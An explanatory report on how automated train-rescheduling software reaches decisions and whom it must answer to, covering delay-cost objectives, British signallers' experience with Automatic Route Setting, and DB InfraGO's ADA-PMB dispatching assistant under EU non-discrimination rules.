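# Explaining and answering for AI decisions in train rescheduling

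## How trains are rescheduled and who is owed an explanation

Train rescheduling means changing the order, route or timing of trains, or whether they run, on the day that delays or a disruption upset the timetable. On most railways, control room staff still do this by hand, largely from experience. Infrastructure managers, the bodies that run the tracks and signals, have begun to test software that predicts conflicts between trains, proposes solutions or carries them out, and a few already use it in daily operation. Nearly every rescheduling decision makes one train wait so that another can go. The waiting train's passengers, its operator, the staff member who approved the decision and the authority that supervises the railway may all want reasons, but not the same ones.

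### From delay to decision

A timetable gives each train a sequence of track sections and a time for each. Most railways divide their track into block sections. *DISPLIB* (Kloster, Luteberget and colleagues, 2025), a library of test problems for dispatching software, explains that each block section may hold only one train at a time. *Self-organizing railway traffic management* (Naldini, Oddi and colleagues, 2026) defines a conflict as a situation in which two or more trains running at their planned speed would use the same piece of track at once. One of them then has to brake or stop. Small deviations require a careful choice of train order and route. A major disruption requires larger timetable changes, which several parties have to agree on.

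A late train usually delays others. Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, attribute the spread of delay in Germany to heavy use of the core network, where nearly every possible slot is taken and little spare time remains between trains to stop one train's delay from affecting the next. Toyama, Kobayashi and colleagues, in *Railway Traffic Management Systems by Machine Learning*, an article from the manufacturer Hitachi, describe how a late train in the rush hour finds more people than usual on the platform, takes longer to load and falls further behind. Resolving one conflict can also create another. A train that waits three minutes at a junction reaches the following single-track stretch three minutes late, and an oncoming train may have to wait for it there.

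In Germany, a dispatcher and a signaller handle the decision. The dispatcher watches a corridor or a larger network and decides which train goes first. The signaller, whom Zieger and Richta call the signal setter, does the safety-related work of setting routes in a compact area and usually receives the dispatcher's instructions by telephone. In Sweden the two roles are less separate. *We're Doing This Together* (Cort, 2020) describes controllers who are each responsible for an area and all the trains running in it.

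These people and any rescheduling program can only request a route from the interlocking, a separate safety system that prevents conflicting routes from being set. In the European signalling specification RCA (2019), the part of the system that is not safety-critical likewise requests changes from a safety layer, which engineers hold to a far stricter standard. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at the manufacturer Alstom, cites the Copenhagen metro's interlocking as a function at the highest safety integrity level, which tolerates less than one hazardous failure in 100 million hours. The paper also reports that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99 per cent accuracy and that railways currently apply AI only outside safety-critical functions.

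A bad rescheduling decision usually ends with trains standing still. If a program requests a series of routes that leaves several trains facing one another with nowhere to go, the interlocking may grant every request, because stationary trains are safe. The harm is delay, missed connections and crowded platforms, and also unfairness if the same company's trains are repeatedly the ones delayed.

The protection is weaker on some lines. Under manual telephone block, staff agree by telephone when a train may enter the section between two stations. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *Summary and safety recommendations* (2017), on an accident in northern Sweden, explains that in such a system local staff in practice use the train order, which fixes who may occupy a section next, as their work instruction. Any error in the order therefore goes directly to the staff who carry it out.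 Hogberg (2022), of the same authority, discusses an accident in northern Sweden that happened despite a well-planned introduction of STEG, a screen-based tool for planning and documenting train movements.

Software still plays a small part in rescheduling. Josyula (2024), in *Machine learning based decision-support for train traffic disturbance management*, reports that dispatchers at the Malmö control centre rescheduled with a pen on printed train graphs, which plot each train's position against time. Dispatchers in Boden, Stockholm and Norrköping had STEG or the related MULTI-STEG on screen but still resolved each conflict themselves. The guidelines of Trafikverket, the Swedish infrastructure manager, give priority to trains that are running to plan, so dispatchers commonly let the punctual train go and hold the late one. They often have about a minute to decide, and Josyula notes that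 they find it hard to weigh the alternatives or justify their choice in that time.

Manual rescheduling is not unique to Malmö. Kloster and colleagues describe it as current practice in the industry, and according to undated slides from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, most national infrastructure managers have no automatic conflict resolution. In *Train Dispatching* (2018), Lamorgese, Mannino and colleagues asked why two or three decades of optimisation research had changed practice so little. The alternative to an AI system is therefore a decision that a dispatcher makes in about a minute by rule of thumb and may also struggle to explain.

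### What the software does

Some programs only predict. AI Sweden, a national centre for applied AI, describes a Swedish project in which Trafikverket wanted better forecasts of when traffic would restart after a disruption. Other programs plot the expected movement of every train and mark where two would conflict, but a person still has to find the solution.

A recommending system proposes a solution. Germany's infrastructure manager is piloting one based on mathematical optimisation. The Spanish company ENYSE demonstrated a very different one in May 2026, which is included in *Real Time Intelligence* (2026), a set of posters from Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership. In ENYSE's design, one large language model proposes a solution and a second challenges it. The result reaches a controller in under a minute, and nothing happens until the controller approves it. ENYSE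 was still testing the system for depots and terminal stations.

Other systems can carry out their own decisions. The Italian firm Mermec demonstrated software with two settings. In one, proposals wait for approval except in emergencies, and in the other, the software detects and resolves conflicts without human involvement. A prototype from the Austrian railway ÖBB falls between the two. In simulation, it solved conflicts involving up to 79 trains in under ten seconds. It marks each conflict on a map and starts a countdown, then applies its own solution if the dispatcher does not step in before time runs out. Not responding therefore has the same effect as approving, and the record will look much the same whether the dispatcher agreed or was busy with something else.

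Software can also act without deciding anything. Uppsala University describes how dispatchers using STEG change the plan by moving lines in the graph, and the system then executes the plan automatically at the scheduled time. Because a dispatcher made the choice, there is still a person to ask why L waited.

The 2026 demonstrations took place mostly in simulators and laboratories, and the firms and railways that built the systems wrote the reports on them. The largest gain came from an optimiser built by the French railway SNCF and Université Gustave Eiffel. Its test cases included three simulated hours at St Lazare station in Paris, with around 100 trains an hour. It cut delay by 50 to 60 per cent on average compared with keeping to the original plan. An experienced dispatcher would presumably also have improved on the original plan, but nobody measured by how much.

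How a program reaches its decisions matters as much for explaining them as how much it is allowed to decide. A rule-based system applies instructions that people wrote in advance, such as "punctual trains first". Lamm, Parrilla Ayuso and Díaz Serrano (2025), in *D48.1 Autonomous Route Setting (AnRS) conceptual studies*, call such systems automatic and reserve "autonomous" for those that adapt and learn. They consider today's railway systems highly automated at best. Rules are easy to state, but Zieger and Richta point out that they settle conflicts one pair at a time, which can cause new conflicts and leaves the railway without a good measure of the overall result.

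An optimising system compares many combinations of routes and times and looks for the one with the lowest value of an objective function, for example total delay weighted by train priority. In the format of Kloster and colleagues, a train that reaches a given point at time $t$ adds a cost of

$$\gamma \cdot \max(0,\ t-\bar t) + \zeta \cdot H(t-\bar t),$$

where $\bar t$ is the time after which lateness counts, $\gamma$ is the price of each further unit of delay, and $\zeta$ is a fixed charge for being late at all ($H$ is 0 before $\bar t$ and 1 from then on). Somebody has to choose these numbers for every train.

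A learned system learns to make choices from examples. Josyula built a dataset of 194,863 conflicts from 18,000 simulated disturbances in southern Sweden to train models that select which train to prioritise. The dispatcher is meant to see the train's name and a confidence level, such as 64 per cent. The answers treated as correct in the data came from an older program that minimised final delays of more than three minutes. A model trained on those answers reflects that way of counting delays, though it contains no explicit rule for it.

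Hitachi combines the approaches. Its program learns from records of what control staff did in past disruptions, and conventional rules then check each plan and force a recalculation if it breaks one. Toyama and colleagues accept that the learned part is a black box, so they display its timetable changes in the same form as those of older systems. Staff can then see which changes the program proposes, but the display does not explain the reasons for them.

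### Two trains and one stretch of track

An invented case shows how much depends on the objective function. A regional train, L, reaches a shared section at 10:02 and needs 8 minutes to cross it. A late express, E, reaches the section at 10:03 and needs 5 minutes to cross. Neither train can overtake the other, and the second must enter and leave at least 2 minutes after the first.

If L goes first, it leaves at 10:10 and E cannot leave before 10:12, 4 minutes later than it would on a clear track. If E goes first, it leaves at 10:08, while L enters at 10:05 and leaves at 10:13, 3 minutes later than if it had gone first. Sending E first therefore causes less total delay in train-minutes.

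If E carries 120 passengers and L carries 200, sending L first causes 4 × 120 = 480 passenger-minutes of delay, and sending E first causes 3 × 200 = 600. L therefore goes first, even though the track and the trains have not changed.

Railways also count delays in other ways. Suppose train L is on time, train E is already ten minutes late, and neither makes up time before its destination.

| What the railway counts | Added cost if L goes first | Added cost if E goes first | Choice |
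|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of train delay | 4 | 3 | E |
| Minutes of passenger delay | 480 | 600 | L |
| Trains that arrive 2 or more minutes late | 0 | 1 | L |
| Minutes of delay, for trains more than 3 minutes late | 4 | 0 | E |

In the third row, E is late whatever happens, so holding it does not lower the punctuality percentage. A railway judged on that percentage therefore has a reason to further delay trains that are already late. In the fourth row, L's three-minute delay is just too short to count as late. The Swedish guideline sends L first because L is on time, which requires no arithmetic.

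A formula can also favour one kind of train without including a term for it. Suppose E arrives $d$ minutes after L and crosses the section $g$ minutes faster. Sending L first delays E by $g + 2 - d$ minutes, and sending E first delays L by $d + 2$. Minimising train-minutes of delay therefore puts E first whenever $g > 2d$, as it does here, since 3 is more than 2. If E had arrived at 10:04, L would have gone first. When two trains arrive close together, the faster one tends to go first, so a company that runs mostly slow stopping trains could have them held repeatedly under a rule that treats every minute alike.

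Dispatchers often cannot weigh delays by the number of passengers affected, because they do not have the numbers. Naldini and colleagues point out that competing train companies may refuse to reveal how full their trains are or what a delay costs them, so a central system can only minimise unweighted delay. They propose that trains negotiate instead, each using its own company's private valuation. In simulated traffic between Segrate and Ospitaletto in Lombardy, their method produced less total delay than a leading central optimiser. They call it fully explainable because one can trace how and why each decision was made. That claim seems too strong for a company whose train lost the negotiation, because the rival valuations that decided the outcome would be kept secret from it.

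Choosing which of these counts to use is a policy decision. Engineers can work out how each one affects L and E, but it is up to the infrastructure manager, or the public authorities that set its duties, to decide whether a late express should hold up a fuller regional train.

### Four audiences

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) covers power grids, railways and air traffic. It names control staff, supervisors and regulators as examples of the people such systems interact with. On a railway, the list should also include train companies and passengers, who live with the decisions but have no control over them.

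The controller has only seconds to decide whether to accept a proposal. For the two trains above, "L first: E loses 4 minutes, L none" would probably be enough explanation, together with a warning about anything the software could not know, such as a faulty door on E. A full account of the calculation would come too late. *The GMOC Model Supporting Development of Systems for Human Control* reports studies of train traffic control in which controllers found automation transparent, and most helpful, when they could clearly see what it was doing and could steer it. A good display may therefore give controllers much of the explanation they need before they ask for it.

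Extra information also takes attention to process, and the evidence on workload is mixed. In a Swedish simulation reported on the Europe's Rail posters, four dispatchers had less work handling infrastructure faults with a support tool than without one. The result is promising, but the group was very small. In a Dutch simulation with 28 staff, linking traffic management to automatic train operation gave controllers more work. The researchers attributed this to a poor fit with existing procedures and too little decision support.

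A train company wants to check later whether the infrastructure manager treated it the same as its competitors, so an explanation at the time of the decision is of little use to it. Because one decision cannot show this, the company needs the rule, the weights and enough comparable cases to see a pattern. Zieger and Richta cite the German infrastructure manager's duty not to discriminate between train companies as a reason to avoid black-box methods.

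For slower decisions, a company may be entitled to a say beforehand. In a dispute brought by the freight company Green Cargo, the Swedish regulator Transportstyrelsen (2025) held that Trafikverket must hear affected parties before deciding on late temporary capacity restrictions. Rescheduling leaves no time for a hearing when two trains are a minute from meeting at a junction, so the company has to have its say when the infrastructure manager sets the rules, or later, when someone reviews how it applied them.

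If E goes first, passengers on L need to hear that they will be three minutes late and whether their connection will wait. The reason also matters, though less urgently. "Lowest total delay" is a good reason for an engineer, but someone about to miss a connection can't act on it. Toyama and colleagues observe that a railway which changes its timetable must inform passengers, reassign crews and be able to explain why the change was necessary. Forecasts help railways inform passengers, and *AIRT AI-baserad Realtidsprognostisering av Trafikinformation* (2023), by Jakobsson, Ludvigsson and colleagues, describes a project in which Trafikverket worked on AI forecasts for traveller information.

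Weeks later, an investigator or regulator asks what happened and who was responsible. Logs provide part of the answer. *Mining railway traffic control logs* (2019) describes how they record the movements of trains from station to station, which show the outcome of dispatchers' decisions, such as swapped orders and cancelled trains. Such a log would show L leaving the shared section at 10:10 and E at 10:12, but not the alternatives on the dispatcher's screen, the passenger figures and weights in force that morning, or whether the dispatcher chose L or let a countdown run out. If the software does not save these details at the time, an investigator will have to guess them.

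### Transparency, explainability and accountability

Transparency means making information available about what a system does, what data it uses and whose rules it follows. Explainability is a system's ability to express the important factors behind a result in a way people can understand, a definition Lefebvre Renard and colleagues take from an international standard. Accountability is an identified party's duty to justify a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. In *Artificial intelligence in railway traffic planning and management*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) use "transparency" more narrowly, as another word for interpretability, the ease with which an observer can understand a model. The wider meaning is more useful here because a train company may care more about who set a model's weights than about how the model works.

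Each can exist without the others. Suppose an infrastructure manager publishes its entire program with all inputs and weights, but no rule obliges anyone to answer complaints. The program is transparent, but a passenger on L could read every line without learning why the train waited, because the decision came from a search through a vast number of combinations. Or suppose the dispatcher's screen gives a clear explanation, showing that sending E first would cause 120 more passenger-minutes of delay than sending L first. If E's owner never sees it and cannot find out where the passenger figures came from, the decision is not transparent, and the owner may have nobody to object to.

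An infrastructure manager can be accountable for a decision it cannot explain. It may have to answer to a regulator for a dispatcher's hunch, or for the output of a model that none of its staff can interpret, though without an explanation it will answer badly. It can also be accountable for procedure alone. In *Prövning av tvist enligt 10 kap. 8 § järnvägsmarknadslagen (2022:365)* (2026), the regulator Transportstyrelsen ruled that Trafikverket's refusal of the train company Snälltåget's request for dispute resolution over two of its trains was inconsistent with Swedish railway market law. Trafikverket therefore had to answer for the refusal, regardless of whether Snälltåget's complaint was right.

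## Automatic route setting in British control rooms

Britain has used software that decides which train goes first since the late 1980s, when Automatic Route Setting (ARS) went into service at the Liverpool Street control centre in London. ARS applies rules that engineers wrote and does not learn, and the same circumstances always lead to the same decision. Even so, signallers who had worked with it for years could not reliably tell what it would do next. Nora Balfe, Sarah Sharples and John Wilson of the University of Nottingham studied why, and what the signallers did about it. Their fieldwork ended by 2010 and describes the equipment of that time. Its advantage over any trial of a new system is that the signallers they observed, interviewed and tested had at least five years' experience.

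British signallers do part of a dispatcher's job. When two trains need the same track, the signaller or ARS decides which goes first.

### How ARS chooses

Balfe (2010) describes how automatic route setting (ARS) works in *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, a doctoral thesis that the infrastructure manager Network Rail helped to fund. Each day ARS downloads the timetable for its area, which gives the route and times for every train. It keeps a list of the trains present and checks whether any two will need the same section of track or lines that cross. If two trains need conflicting routes at the same moment, ARS calculates a weighted delay for each train from the train's priority, current lateness and timetabled path ahead. It then sets the route that should cause the least delay, provided the interlocking allows it.

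Engineers had to program the weights separately for every workstation, and they could not get every case right. One signaller complained that trains gained priority as they got later, so a late freight train could cross in front of several expresses and make them all brake. Correcting a weight meant paying for a data change and extensive tests. Unless the fault affected safety, signallers usually had to tolerate it until the next upgrade.

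ARS also does not plan ahead. It repeats its calculation every ten seconds and acts on the result immediately, so it cannot show signallers its next move in advance. Even a signaller who knows the timetable and the formula might not know which of two late trains will go first, because that depends on where both trains are when the calculation runs.

### What the signaller sees and can change

Each train appears on the screens as a short code, which is blue when ARS is routing the train to its timetable and pink when the signaller has to route it, often because the timetable entry is missing or incomplete. The screens show a route only after ARS has set it.

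Signallers can query the automatic route setting (ARS) system about a train. The reply may be that another train has priority, but this is an unreliable explanation because the next calculation can reverse the choice. One signaller had seen a freight train get its route 30 seconds after such a reply. Another had learned to rely on the reply when it gave a fixed waiting time and to ignore it when it cited priority. Balfe never saw anyone make a query at an Ashford workstation where signallers had to leave a signalling screen to do so.

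A signaller can overrule ARS by setting a route before it does, taking one train out of its control or switching it off in part of the area. Most signallers preferred a quicker method, the reminder. On older equipment this was a cap over a lever or button, which stopped the signaller from setting a route onto a blocked line. The electronic version also stops ARS from setting a route to or from a signal. A signaller who wants train L to go before train E can put a reminder in front of E and remove it once L has passed.

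This works, but it uses a safety device to manage traffic. One signaller feared that the practice was training colleagues to remove reminders. Balfe warned that someone under pressure might remove one that protected people on the track. She proposed a separate "inhibitor" that would do the same job but look different.

### Who steps in

Balfe sat beside signallers to find out how much they used these controls. She made 24 observations of 21 signallers at eight workstations in four control centres. Each observation lasted 90 minutes, in the late afternoon, and every five seconds she noted what the signaller was doing. On average, signallers spent 48 per cent of the time just watching the screens, 9 per cent intervening and 22 per cent on things other than signalling, such as chatting to colleagues. Time spent intervening ranged from 1 to 19 per cent and varied widely even between signallers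 who handled almost identical traffic at the same workstation.

Afterwards the signallers rated 19 statements about ARS on a five-point scale. Balfe compared those who had intervened most with those who had intervened least, allowing for differences between workstations. The groups differed most clearly in their understanding of ARS. Signallers who largely left it alone were more likely to say that they knew how it worked and why it made its decisions. They also found it more predictable and trusted it more overall. Ratings of competence did not separate the groups, although earlier laboratory research, much of it on a simulated pasteurisation plant, had suggested that people use automation when they consider it reliable and competent.

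The comparison was small, with eight signallers who intervened little and five who intervened often. It covered 19 statements and three kinds of behaviour, and nine of the 57 tests showed a difference, where chance alone would produce about three. The result also does not show that competence is unimportant. The signallers all agreed that ARS did well in normal running, and most thought it did badly in disruption, so there was little disagreement for the comparison to detect. Understanding ARS may lead signallers to intervene less, but intervening less also lets them see more of what ARS does, which may help them understand it.

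The questionnaire recorded only how well signallers thought they understood ARS. Six of them disagreed that ARS would always make the same routing decision in the same circumstances, although a fixed program would.

### Working with surprises

Balfe also interviewed eight signallers and two experts who used to be signallers, and analysed eight recordings of about three hours each that other researchers had made in 1999. Predictability was the most common subject, with 53 comments from 12 people. One signaller said ARS still surprised him after 17 years.

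Some surprises arose because ARS lacked information. It could give priority to a train that could not move, hold every conflicting train behind it and report nothing. The signaller then had to work out which train was causing the standstill and remove it from the system.

Signallers coped by learning where ARS went wrong, even if they did not know why. They watched the approaches to troublesome junctions, placed reminders ahead of a known bad decision, or switched an area off until a difficult group of trains had passed. They worried about delay rather than safety, because they had complete faith in the interlocking. Even so, they would leave the workstation for only two to five minutes.

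One control centre had a simpler version of ARS. There had been no money to program it for the centre's junctions, so it ran trains to the timetable and did not choose between them. A signaller there, the only interviewee to praise ARS without reservation, found it entirely predictable. When it once sent a train an unexpected way, he checked the timetable, saw that the train's route had changed and concluded that ARS was right. He could look up the reason, but signallers at other centres could not see the weights that ARS used to decide conflicts.

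Control centres also had to decide who was responsible for a bad decision by ARS. Practice varied, but most commonly the signaller was responsible for any delay unless ARS had done something new. News of the new behaviour then spread, and signallers were expected to prevent a repeat. One signaller did not accept this and thought it better not to intervene, because if he stopped a stupid move by ARS, he would be held responsible for the delay.

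### Workload when a platform closes

In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested six signallers from a London control centre on a training simulator. Each worked the same half hour of traffic once by hand, once with ARS, and once with auto-routes, a simpler aid that sends every arriving train along a path the signaller has chosen. After 15 minutes the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. Signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes, and the simulator scored the whole session against the timetable.

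| | Mean workload before closure | Mean workload after closure | Mean score | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 4.40 | 5.52 | 75% | 4.0 |
| Auto-routes | 3.31 | 4.37 | 82% | 5.0 |
| ARS | 1.77 | 3.69 | 85% | 1.9 |

Workload was lowest throughout with automatic route setting (ARS), which also gave the most consistent results. But workload with ARS doubled when the platform closed, as signallers took over the affected routes and used reminders to restrict ARS. During a disruption, signallers most need to know what the software is about to do, but they also have the least attention to spare for reading an explanation.

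Auto-routes scored nearly as well as ARS and are far less complex. The three-point gap was not statistically significant, and two of the six signallers did better with auto-routes. A study of six people and one kind of disruption is too small to rank the two systems reliably. Each session also received only one score, which doesn't show how well the signallers did after the closure.

### What the researchers proposed

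Balfe drew up 12 principles of good automation from earlier research and used them to organise her recommendations. She wanted automation to show its planned actions continuously, and far enough ahead for the signaller to step in. She suggested that signallers should be able to give a train priority, lock a decision in place or lay out a path round a blockage for the software to use. Sweden's STEG goes further by having the dispatcher make the plan, so there is much less to predict.

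Balfe also questioned whether railways needed ARS to make complicated choices. A simpler program could run trains in timetable order, or first come, first served.

Signallers could easily foresee the decisions of a simple rule, but they would often have to overrule them. In the earlier example, L reaches the shared section on time at 10:02 and E arrives at 10:03, ten minutes late. First come, first served sends L first. Strict timetable order sends E first because E was due at 9:53, and would hold L even if E were forty minutes late. Balfe's suggestion that signallers should be able to switch ARS between rules would help, since whoever picks the rule knows which one is in force.

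Golightly and Dadashi, in *How do principles for human-centred automation apply to Disruption Management Decision Support?*, apply ten of the principles to tools for larger disruptions. They conclude that controllers need to see the reasoning behind each option and to adjust the program's parameters repeatedly as an incident develops, and that responsibility should stay with the controllers. They also warn that staff may disregard a tool they encounter only in emergencies, which is a reason to prefer software that controllers can get to know on ordinary days.

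### From fixed rules to learned ones

Signallers managed ARS by learning how it usually behaved, but a system that keeps learning may not behave consistently. The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), a British rail industry body, has drawn up seven human-factors principles for AI, based on 187 academic papers and checked with international experts. In *Optimising human/AI performance by integrating human factors into the design and operation*, Leach explains why AI needs its own principles. Conventional automation does the same thing until somebody re-tunes it, whereas AI gives probabilistic results and may behave differently after it enters service. Staff therefore find it harder to form and maintain a mental model that lets them predict what the system will do. One of the RSSB principles calls for appropriate levels of explainability and transparency.

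Leach illustrates this with an invented camera system that looks for safety risks on station platforms. A safety officer sees it repeatedly flag people in hoodies, and so first spots the problem much as signallers spotted the quirks of ARS. The system can show which factors it used, and an investigation finds that it has learned to associate hoodies with trespassing. Engineers then recalibrate the system, which makes some of what the officer has learned about it out of date.

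ARS complicates the contrast between static, predictable systems and learned ones. It is static, yet signallers found it unpredictable because they could see neither its weights nor its next decision. A learned model such as Josyula's, which selects the train to prioritise, can also be static, giving the same answer to the same inputs until somebody retrains it. Controllers might learn to predict such a model too, although quirks could be harder to spot in a model with many inputs.

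How a system is updated probably matters more than whether its rules were written or learned. ARS was expensive to change, so its faults remained for years, but what signallers knew about those faults also stayed true. Retraining a model may be much easier, but it can alter decisions that nobody meant to change.

Research on controllers and AI offers little help so far. In *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025) examined in depth 25 studies published since 2015, only two of them on railways. Twelve dealt with trust, but few measured it rigorously. They call for studies that follow users over time. Such studies would be needed to find out whether controllers can build a working knowledge of a learned system, or whether they come to rely on it too much.

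Updates also make it harder to assign blame for delays. The usual British practice was to excuse a signaller the first time ARS made a particular mistake, but not the second. That is reasonable as long as the software keeps making the same mistakes. After retraining, an old mistake may disappear and a new one appear at the same junction, so a signaller who acts on experience may cause a delay. Before each update, the infrastructure manager could run the old and new versions on the same past conflicts and show controllers where the decisions differ. Without such a warning, it would be hard to justify blaming the signaller.

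## Deutsche Bahn's dispatching assistant and fairness between train companies

DB InfraGO, Germany's main infrastructure manager, belongs to the Deutsche Bahn group, as do several of the train companies that use its tracks. Those companies share the tracks with competitors. When a DB InfraGO dispatcher holds a competitor's train to let a Deutsche Bahn train past, the competitor will want to know why. DB InfraGO is now piloting ADA-PMB, a computer program that recommends such decisions, but saying that the program recommended the hold would not be much of an explanation. The name is short for a German phrase that means automatic dispatching assistance based on a production model of operations. Zieger and Richta, who both work for DB InfraGO, defend the program's design partly with such competitors in mind.

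### From snapshot to recommendation

At the start of each run, the program loads data from the operations centres: a detailed map of the tracks with every signal and stopping place, a list of closed or restricted sections, the timetable, the latest reported position of each train and the routes that the interlocking has already set. It takes a snapshot of this data and drops whatever lies outside the area and period under study. Zieger and Richta explain that looking twenty minutes ahead is often enough, because too much can change over a longer period. Single-track lines with passing places far apart need a longer period.

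The program then lists each train's possible routes and, for each route, a set of speed profiles, which are different ways of accelerating and braking along it. A train must be able to stop at any main signal and pull away again. In a small example, this requirement alone produces ten profiles between two signals. The program also records which routes exclude one another.

The optimiser uses these lists to pick a route and a speed profile for each train and an order for the trains on each section. It minimises the total delay at customer stops, adjusted for train priorities. The plan must respect running times, scheduled stops and technical rules for safe operation, and must not create new conflicts within the area. The commercial solver Gurobi has a limit of 60 seconds to find the plan. Slides by Richta (2025) give a target of under 30 seconds for urban railways, where trains behave more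 alike.

When the time is up, the program checks the optimality gap. Let $U$ be the cost of the best plan found so far and $B$ a cost that the solver has proved no plan can beat. The usual definition of the gap is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{U-B}{U}.$$

If the best plan found causes 100 weighted minutes of delay and the solver has proved that no plan can cause less than 92, the optimum lies between 92 and 100 and the gap is 8 per cent. ADA-PMB recommends a plan only if the gap is 10 per cent or less. Otherwise, the run yields no recommendation. Zieger and Richta suggest, as an example of a quality target, that at least 90 per cent of runs at peak times should meet this limit. Failures are probably most common in the most complicated situations, since those are hardest to solve, and a dispatcher would then lose the program's help when it was most useful.

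The trains have moved in the meantime, so the program compares the plan with their latest positions and recommends actions that follow the plan as closely as still possible. It might recommend letting a train overtake, changing the order in which two trains join a line or using another track. A separate window beside the main control screens shows the trains, their delays, the place and the time left to act. The dispatcher can press thumbs up or thumbs down to send anonymous feedback to the developers.

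To use a recommendation, the dispatcher has to read it, find the same trains on the main screens, judge whether it makes sense and telephone the signaller. Zieger and Richta admit that this is unsatisfactory and that recommendations go unused when many conflicts arise at once.

They want to move the recommendations onto the main screens. In their example, train 1234 is on time and the faster train 567 is running behind it, three minutes late. A warning symbol marks the conflict. The dispatcher clicks on the symbol, sees a proposal for 567 to overtake and the effects of the change, and accepts or rejects the proposal. An accepted proposal goes to the signaller's screen, and the signaller can also accept or reject it. The two need to telephone each other only if they disagree. According to Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers*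 (2025), Richta told a conference in November 2025 that the recommendations should appear on the main screens by December 2026 and that the digital link to signallers should be complete by the end of 2027.

Two people would then have to approve each change, and each approval could leave a record. Such records would be easier for an investigator to use than the current anonymous thumb ratings and telephone calls. Some lines, however, have no separate dispatcher. On parts of the route from Munich to Lindau, the signaller receives the recommendation, decides on it, checks that it is safe and carries it out, so nobody else reviews the choice between the trains.

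### Where the pilots run and how often staff follow the advice

Zieger and Richta list six areas but say they cannot disclose the exact locations. Richta's slides from September 2025 name the pilots, and the numbers of trains match, so the places in the last column below are fairly safe inferences.

| Area | Train journeys per day | Traffic | Pilot with a matching number of trains |
|---|---|---|---|
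| 1 | 1,800 | Urban | Berlin S-Bahn, parts of the east–west lines and eastern ring |
| 2 | 500 | Urban, local, long-distance, freight | Frankfurt–Hanau |
| 3 | 2,200 | Urban, local, long-distance, freight | Frankfurt–Riedstadt-Goddelau |
| 4 | 950 | Urban, local, long-distance, freight | Stuttgart–Plochingen |
| 5 | 900 | Urban | Munich S-Bahn, central section |
| 6 | 500 | Urban, local, long-distance, freight | Munich S-Bahn, branches to Freising and Geltendorf |

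DB InfraGO has since added the lines from Löhne to Bad Bentheim, from Munich to Lindau and through the Kinzig valley east of Hanau. The slides list the Berlin pilot, which began in 2020, as ended. A competing company can therefore tell roughly where the program has given advice about its trains, which it could not do from the paper alone.

The only measured results come from the Frankfurt area and concern recommendations about which train should go first where lines join. Staff followed about 70 per cent of them (7,183 followed, 3,048 not). Richta reports that trains running in the recommended order gained about 100 seconds against the timetable on average, compared with trains running in a different order. The effect varied a lot from place to place and was weak at Frankfurt's main station. The 70 per cent and 100-second figures already appear in Richta and Deutsch (2024), in *KI in der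 Disposition für eine modernere Bahn*, so they describe the pilot's early years.

These numbers are encouraging but hard to interpret. They are based on the order in which trains ran, so a dispatcher who made the recommended choice without looking at the window would count as having followed the advice. The comparison may also mislead because dispatchers chose which recommendations to follow. A dispatcher may reject one because a train has a faulty door or a missing driver, and that train would have lost time whatever the order. A fairer test would switch the recommendations on and off at random for comparable periods.

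Competitors may be most interested in the 3,048 cases in which staff departed from the advice. Even a neutral program would not prevent favouritism if dispatchers took its advice when it helped Deutsche Bahn trains and ignored it when it did not. There is no evidence that they do this, but neither set of slides sorts the cases by train company, which would be an easy way to check.

### Where machine learning comes in

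ADA-PMB contains a learned component that helps the solver meet its time limit by giving it hints. Modern solvers accept hints, which are suggestions about where to start searching among the possible plans. A good hint saves time, and the solver can ignore a bad one.

The program prepares its hints in several ways. Simple calculations supply lower limits, such as the shortest time in which a train can get from one point to another. Other rules keep the parts of the previous run's solution that still seem valid, since traffic rarely changes completely within a minute or so. For trains whose earlier solution is no longer usable, a learned model predicts the speed profile. DB InfraGO trained this model on past traffic situations and the solutions that the optimiser had found for them.

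The model was trained to imitate the optimiser, so any bias it has should come mostly from the objective function, where people can at least look for it. A model trained on human dispatchers' decisions could pick up any habit they had of favouring one company's trains.

Richta says the learned speed hints improve performance by up to about 10 per cent. Her team also tested a model that predicted whether two trains should swap places, but it brought no significant gain and DB InfraGO does not use it. The learned component therefore never directly proposes which train should go first, unlike Josyula's models, which are designed to make that choice.

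The hints may still have some influence. The solver has only 60 seconds, and when several plans are nearly equal, where it starts looking may determine which one it finds first. A hint that a train will brake to a stop before a junction is also close to a hint that it will wait there. The hints cannot get a poor plan accepted, because the 10 per cent test applies however the solver found the plan. DB InfraGO could measure any remaining influence by solving old snapshots again without hints and counting how often a different company's train ends up waiting.

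### The duty to treat companies alike

Zieger and Richta argue that a learned model may find good solutions but is largely a black box, so it is hard to explain why it chose a particular solution or to prove that the solution is the best one. Because an infrastructure manager must not discriminate between train companies, they conclude that such methods do not seem feasible for DB InfraGO. An optimiser considers the whole area at once and reports its distance from a proven optimum, which they think helps the infrastructure manager show that it has followed the rules.

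The duty comes from the European Union's *Directive 2012/34/EU* (2012). Article 7b, added in 2016, requires member states to ensure that traffic management is transparent and non-discriminatory, and that the people making the decisions have no conflict of interest. It also entitles train companies to full and timely information about disruptions that concern them. According to the European Commission, one purpose of the 2016 changes was to prevent discrimination by infrastructure managers that belong to the same group as a train company, as DB InfraGO does.

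A company that feels unfairly treated can appeal to a regulator, and the directive's article on the *Regulatory body* lists traffic management among the grounds for appeal. Richta told the November conference that ADA-PMB treats all companies equally and that the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, carries out rigorous checks to prevent bias towards Deutsche Bahn trains. This is DB InfraGO's account of its own supervision, and Railway Gazette International gives no details of what the regulator checks. It matters considerably whether officials inspect the weights, the recommendations or staff's final decisions.

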